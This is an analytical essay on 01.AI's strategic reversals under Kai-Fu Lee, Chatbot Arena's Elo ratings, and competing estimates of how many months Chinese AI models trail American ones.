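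Prices can also fall faster than costs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at open-weight models, because competition between hosting companies keeps them from charging much of a premium. Better algorithms lowered the price about threefold a year, and cheaper hardware lowered it a little further. They attributed part of the remaining fall to competition, which reduced profit margins. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold in a year and the cost of producing it falls only fourfold, customers gain at the sellers' expense, and a small seller with no other income is in trouble.

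Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Falling prices helped companies that were content with last year's quality, but those that wanted to stay at the front had to spend more each year while their older models lost value.

### 01.AI gives up the largest models

At the May press session, Lee said 01.AI wanted the best Chinese model at every size. Huang Wenhao, who ran its model training, added that it would keep building bigger ones because its mission was AGI. Within weeks, Lee abandoned the biggest, Yi-X-Large, a planned larger version of Yi-Large. He said he made the decision between May and June 2024 in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), a translated interview by the Chinese outlet LatePost. He had either just made that decision or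 was about to when he told Tencent Technology that 01.AI would go on "iterating top models".

The public learned in January 2025 that 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud had set up a joint laboratory. Most of the people who trained 01.AI's models and ran its computing systems were becoming employees of Alibaba, which was already an investor in 01.AI. 01.AI kept a small team to train medium-sized models that were fast and cheap to run. Alibaba's larger models would label data and produce training examples for the smaller ones.

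Lee put the cost of a cluster of 5,000 to 10,000 chips at $200 million to $300 million a year. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was just over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. A cluster would have cost roughly 14 to 21 times that, a gap too large for any plausible gain in retention to close.

He also said he had changed his mind because only large companies could afford the largest models, the returns to scaling were shrinking, and investors had started asking about profits much sooner than in earlier AI booms. Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap. He argued that nobody has to rebuild Android to make a good phone app, and noted that Microsoft's first product was a modest programming tool.

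Lee's record gives this defence some support. In March 2024, before any of these events, he told a *Fortune* forum in Hong Kong that too many start-ups belonged to researchers "who care only about making a great model" and that this "science fair phase" had to end (Hetzner, 2024, *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*).

Lee's statements about 01.AI have held up less well. In October 2024, five months after the comparison with Tesla, the company launched Yi-Lightning at 0.99 yuan per million tokens, less than a tenth of the price he had said demanding customers wouldn't mind paying. A more efficient design explains some of the difference. In late November he said that a company got better results by keeping its model, infrastructure and application teams together. Within six weeks, most of the model and infrastructure teams were moving to Alibaba. In December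 he said at T-EDGE that the best closed models beat open ones and that most businesses would do better working with a model company than adapting an open model themselves. By March 2025 he was selling a product built on an open model and predicting that open source would win.

The last reversal is the easiest to excuse. DeepSeek had released a far stronger open model in the meantime, and Lee followed a rule he had given LatePost before DeepSeek's success, that no company should cling to pre-training once it could no longer beat open models. But the reversal undermines the idea he was promoting in mid-2024, that a start-up could train models near the top of the world rankings and earn enough from them to keep going. TC-PMF was a good argument against 01.AI's strategy at the time, and Lee seems to have realized this before he said so in public.

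### Building on DeepSeek

The new product connected DeepSeek's models to a company's own databases and gave its staff tools for building applications. Lee compared DeepSeek to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which is of little use to most people without the layers of software on top. One chief executive asked his employees what they used DeepSeek for, and they said fortune-telling. The platform, Wanzhi (万智), is a separate product from the consumer assistant Wanzhi (万知).

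In a Bloomberg interview that month, which 01.AI published in Chinese and English, Lee predicted that the makers of large models in China would probably narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Free open models made it hard to charge for a model by itself, and investors no longer wanted to fund new models. ByteDance could justify the expense because it had the most customers to spread it over. In the English version, Lee said most markets have room for only two companies, and everyone else "dies". His wording in the Chinese version is gentler, and he allowed for a fourth or fifth maker.

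The field hasn't narrowed that far. In January 2026, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) still referred to "Four Heavenly Kings" in open source alone. *SHF2026|Mars Xue* (Xue, 2026), a July record of a Shanghai forum, shows a vice president of MiniMax, which was not on Lee's list, presenting the company as an active competitor. Lee gave no deadline and left room for extra survivors, so his forecast is hard to disprove. He also had a reason to like it, because a market with a few model makers and many companies building on their models suited the business he had just entered.

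Lee scorned enterprise contracts in 2024, when a deal worth a few million yuan lost money for its supplier. By January 2025 he was negotiating contracts of more than 10 million yuan, mostly for software. In a Tencent News interview in November 2025, he described 01.AI as a company that trained leading open models further and adapted them for customers. He called 2026 "Year Zero" for businesses using teams of cooperating agents. In May 2026 he told executives that AI projects were a waste of money if they did not improve a company's financial results, according to 环球网, which listed the insurer AIA among 01.AI's clients.

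## Competition between China and the United States

The gap between Chinese and American AI can mean the time a Chinese model takes to match an American one, the difference in computing power, or the difference in how much people and companies use AI. China can be close on one measure and far behind on another. By Lee's figures, 01.AI's best model in May 2024 was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Google, while the company had only 5 percent of their computing power. Lee explained his view at a press session that month, just over three weeks before the BAAI conference.

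### Yi-Large in the Chatbot Arena

Lee held that session to announce that Yi-Large had ranked seventh among 44 models in the Chatbot Arena, a public website where the group LMSYS compares models (Wenxuecity, 2024). The six models above it came from three companies, so Lee could say at the BAAI conference that 01.AI stood just behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Yi-Large tied with GPT-4o for first in the Arena's separate Chinese-language ranking.

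A visitor to the Arena types a question, reads answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players also use. Every model starts with the same rating. The difference between two ratings then gives the chance that model A will beat model B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

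R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the vote, A's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the change. Suppose A has 1,200 points, B has 1,300 and K is 32. A's expected chance of winning, P, is then 36 percent. A gains about 20 points from B if it wins, but loses only about 12 to B if B wins, as expected.

Huang Wenhao of 01.AI gave a good reason to trust this method. Developers can tune a model for a fixed set of test questions, but they can't predict what thousands of strangers will ask. To his credit, Lee also preferred the Arena to Stanford's AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 acts as the judge, even though Yi-Large ranked higher on AlpacaEval.

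Still, the rating only records which answers people liked. A voter may prefer a confident, tidy answer to a correct one, and someone who asks a hard question often can't tell whether the answer is right. Huang said Yi-Large did even better on the Arena's separate list for hard questions, but that list relied on the same voters. The rating also doesn't account for what an answer costs, and small differences mean little because a model that leads by 20 points should win only 53 percent of the time.

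A model's rank also depends on which rivals take part. In May Lee admitted that he couldn't be sure Yi-Large was China's best model, because only three Chinese models had entered. In June he told Tencent Technology that Yi-Large ranked first among Chinese models and that 01.AI was the only Chinese company in the global top tier. Geopolitechs' translation of these remarks doesn't mention the small number of Chinese entrants.

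Lee estimated the six-month lag by comparing release dates. Yi-Large came out in May and beat every model released before the previous November, while nearly all the models ranked above it dated from 2024. The method is sensible, but it understates the lag because it measures it on the day of a new release, when it is shortest. It also leaves out anything the American companies had not yet released.

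Lee then claimed that 01.AI had cut the lag from between seven and ten years to six months in one year. The larger figure was how much earlier OpenAI and Google had started researching large models, so he was comparing two different things. Huang told the same reporters that 01.AI had never been that far behind.

Outside evidence from the time also put American models ahead. HKU Business School's *中美大语言模型竞逐* describes a test of 16 American and Chinese models in the first half of 2024. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first in English, followed by Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2. In July, Shao (2024) judged in *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference* that Chinese developers were still catching up with Silicon Valley. Neither source gives the lag in months.

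### Zhang Hongjiang on talent and applications

On the March 2024 panel that ChinaTalk translated, Zhang Hongjiang said that a country's strength in AI came from talent, hardware and data. He thought China had many ways to make up for a lack of data. On talent, he cited a ranking of institutions by number of AI papers published, in which MIT came tenth, behind nine Chinese institutions. He concluded that China had plenty of researchers but had to turn quantity into quality. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index shows the same contrast. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, China holds 74 percent of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of the citations.

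Li Hang of ByteDance said on the panel that OpenAI was a step ahead. He said Chinese companies understood the scientific principles, which were public, but had not yet mastered the engineering. He also called the shortage of computing power a relatively short-term problem, which has turned out to be wrong. According to ChinaTalk's translation, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, still thought in January 2026 that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's.

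Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang disagreed about applications. Li Hang expected Chinese companies to do well there, as they had with the mobile internet. Zhang Hongjiang warned that "this time may be really different", because a general model can absorb the work of many specialised products. In his view, a specialised model that scores 70 risks being replaced by a general one that scores 90. Li Hang replied that a small model might also score 90 on its own task and cost much less. Zhang Hongjiang added that Chinese businesses bought far less software than American ones, which he took as a sign of low productivity.

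Lee was more confident in May, when he said that Chinese companies were better than American ones at execution, products and business models. In early 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that China would lead in consumer applications but lag in business use, because Chinese companies were unwilling to pay subscription fees. He had made a similar complaint in 2024.

### From three months to twelve

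In the same interview, Lee said the lag had shrunk to about three months when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, then grown to perhaps twelve because of Google's Gemini. He expected it to keep changing, with six months as the midpoint. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that China trailed by three to six months and that he had been saying so for a year and a half.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score, provides a check on these numbers. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Lee's midpoint is very close to that average, but his November estimate was too low. The best Chinese score in the index by then was 145.3, for Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so China was already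 at least seven months behind.

### Few chips and a known path

Lee explained the pattern with the moon landing. The first country to put a person on the moon had the hardest task, and its success made the second attempt easier even for people who didn't know how it was done. Chinese engineers might reproduce a result by reverse engineering, working from first principles, or distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, similarly said in January 2026 that once somebody had shown that a method worked, Chinese teams could usually reproduce it within months, but that too few of them took on problems that might have no solution.

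This explains why the lag stays short, but it also suggests that China will find it hard to take the lead, because a company that waits for someone else to prove an idea can't be first with it. Lee acknowledged that the great majority of breakthroughs came from the United States.

He also thought the shortage of chips had helped DeepSeek. In March 2025 he told Bloomberg that the company had so few that it had to make them ten times more effective. Epoch AI's data give this some support. It estimates that R1 took about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and R1 scored far higher. R1 also slightly outscored xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and took nearly 90 times as much. (Like OpenAI's o1, R1 gains from extra computation per answer, so the comparison is somewhat generous.)

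Having fewer chips isn't necessarily an advantage. Lin agreed that scarcity forces engineers to be efficient, but he said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. Lee said all the American companies studied the model DeepSeek published. Those companies can use the same efficient methods on many more chips.

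Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also see other explanations for China's progress. On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separated what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled models. They asked how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends heavily on the leader would slow down too, and today's lag in months doesn't measure that dependence.

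### One genius or a study group

Lee has compared each of the leading American companies to a genius who expects to win the Nobel Prize by solving AGI alone. If the first company to build AGI will crush all the others, it makes sense to keep its methods secret and to spend $50 billion in the hope of being worth $50 trillion. He compared Chinese companies to a study group of very smart students who publish their models and learn from one another. The owners of the Chinese companies want a profit every quarter. He said Alibaba wasn't going to lose $10 billion in the next quarter, but OpenAI could.

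Private investment in AI in 2025 was indeed far larger in the United States than in China, at $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion, according to Stanford's index, though CIW notes that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Free models have also spread as Lee expected. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt, according to The Record. The chairs have a reason to exaggerate the trend, since they want to bar these models from federal contract work, but they named well-known companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

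Lee's account of why Chinese companies share is less convincing. On the March 2024 panel, Li Hang gave a simpler explanation, which he credited to the computer scientist Harry Shum: the best company keeps its model closed, and the third or fourth may publish to gain some advantage. On that theory, Chinese companies publish because they are behind and would stop if they took the lead.

The contrast between open Chinese models and closed American ones also has many exceptions. Yi-Large was closed. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, told staff in September 2024 that open-source models had no advantage in efficiency or cost, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service, while OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models. In January 2026 Tang Jie,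 the founder of Zhipu AI, warned that publishing models made Chinese developers feel good, but that the gap with the United States might still be widening because most American models were closed.

Lee told Bloomberg in March 2025 that open source "will be the winner". He has a good case on price and adoption, but the most capable models are still closed. He also stands to gain if he is right, given 01.AI's new business. In November 2025, he told Bloomberg that the company didn't care which developer won as long as open source moved forward.

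He also thought it "almost certain" that a future bad outcome from AI would come from an American company, because those companies were in a hurry and had more powerful models. If he is right, the danger from Chinese models will grow as they catch up. Publishing the weights adds another risk, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The comparison is between open and closed models, but the strongest open models in its data are Chinese. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the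 possibility that export controls and a crackdown on distillation would cause a lag of up to nine months.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, May 2024 | Yi-Large and the Arena's leaders | 6 months |
| Lee, on January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and American models | about 3 months |
| Lee, November 2025 | Leading models | 3–6 months |
| Lee, early 2026 | Leading models after Gemini's advance | perhaps 12 months |
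| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Leading models, as a possibility | up to 9 months |

Some of the spread comes from the method. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, so its lag could reasonably be anything from five to eight months.

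News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford's figure for March, 2.7 percent, comes from Arena ratings, where a percentage means very little because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink it without changing any predicted vote. If the leader had 1,500 points, a gap of 2.7 percent would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time.

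Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did better still. In the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published in July, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which results to publish, so these numbers probably show K3 at its best.

A country can also build the best models without leading in their use. The United States ranks 24th in the world for the share of its population that uses generative AI, at 28.3 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore, according to The Next Web (2026).

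A six-month lag also represents more than three times the difference in ability that it did when Lee first used the figure, although his estimate has stayed roughly right in months. On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. It rose by about 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. At those rates, being six months behind meant trailing by less than 2 points in mid-2024 and by nearly 6 in early 2026.
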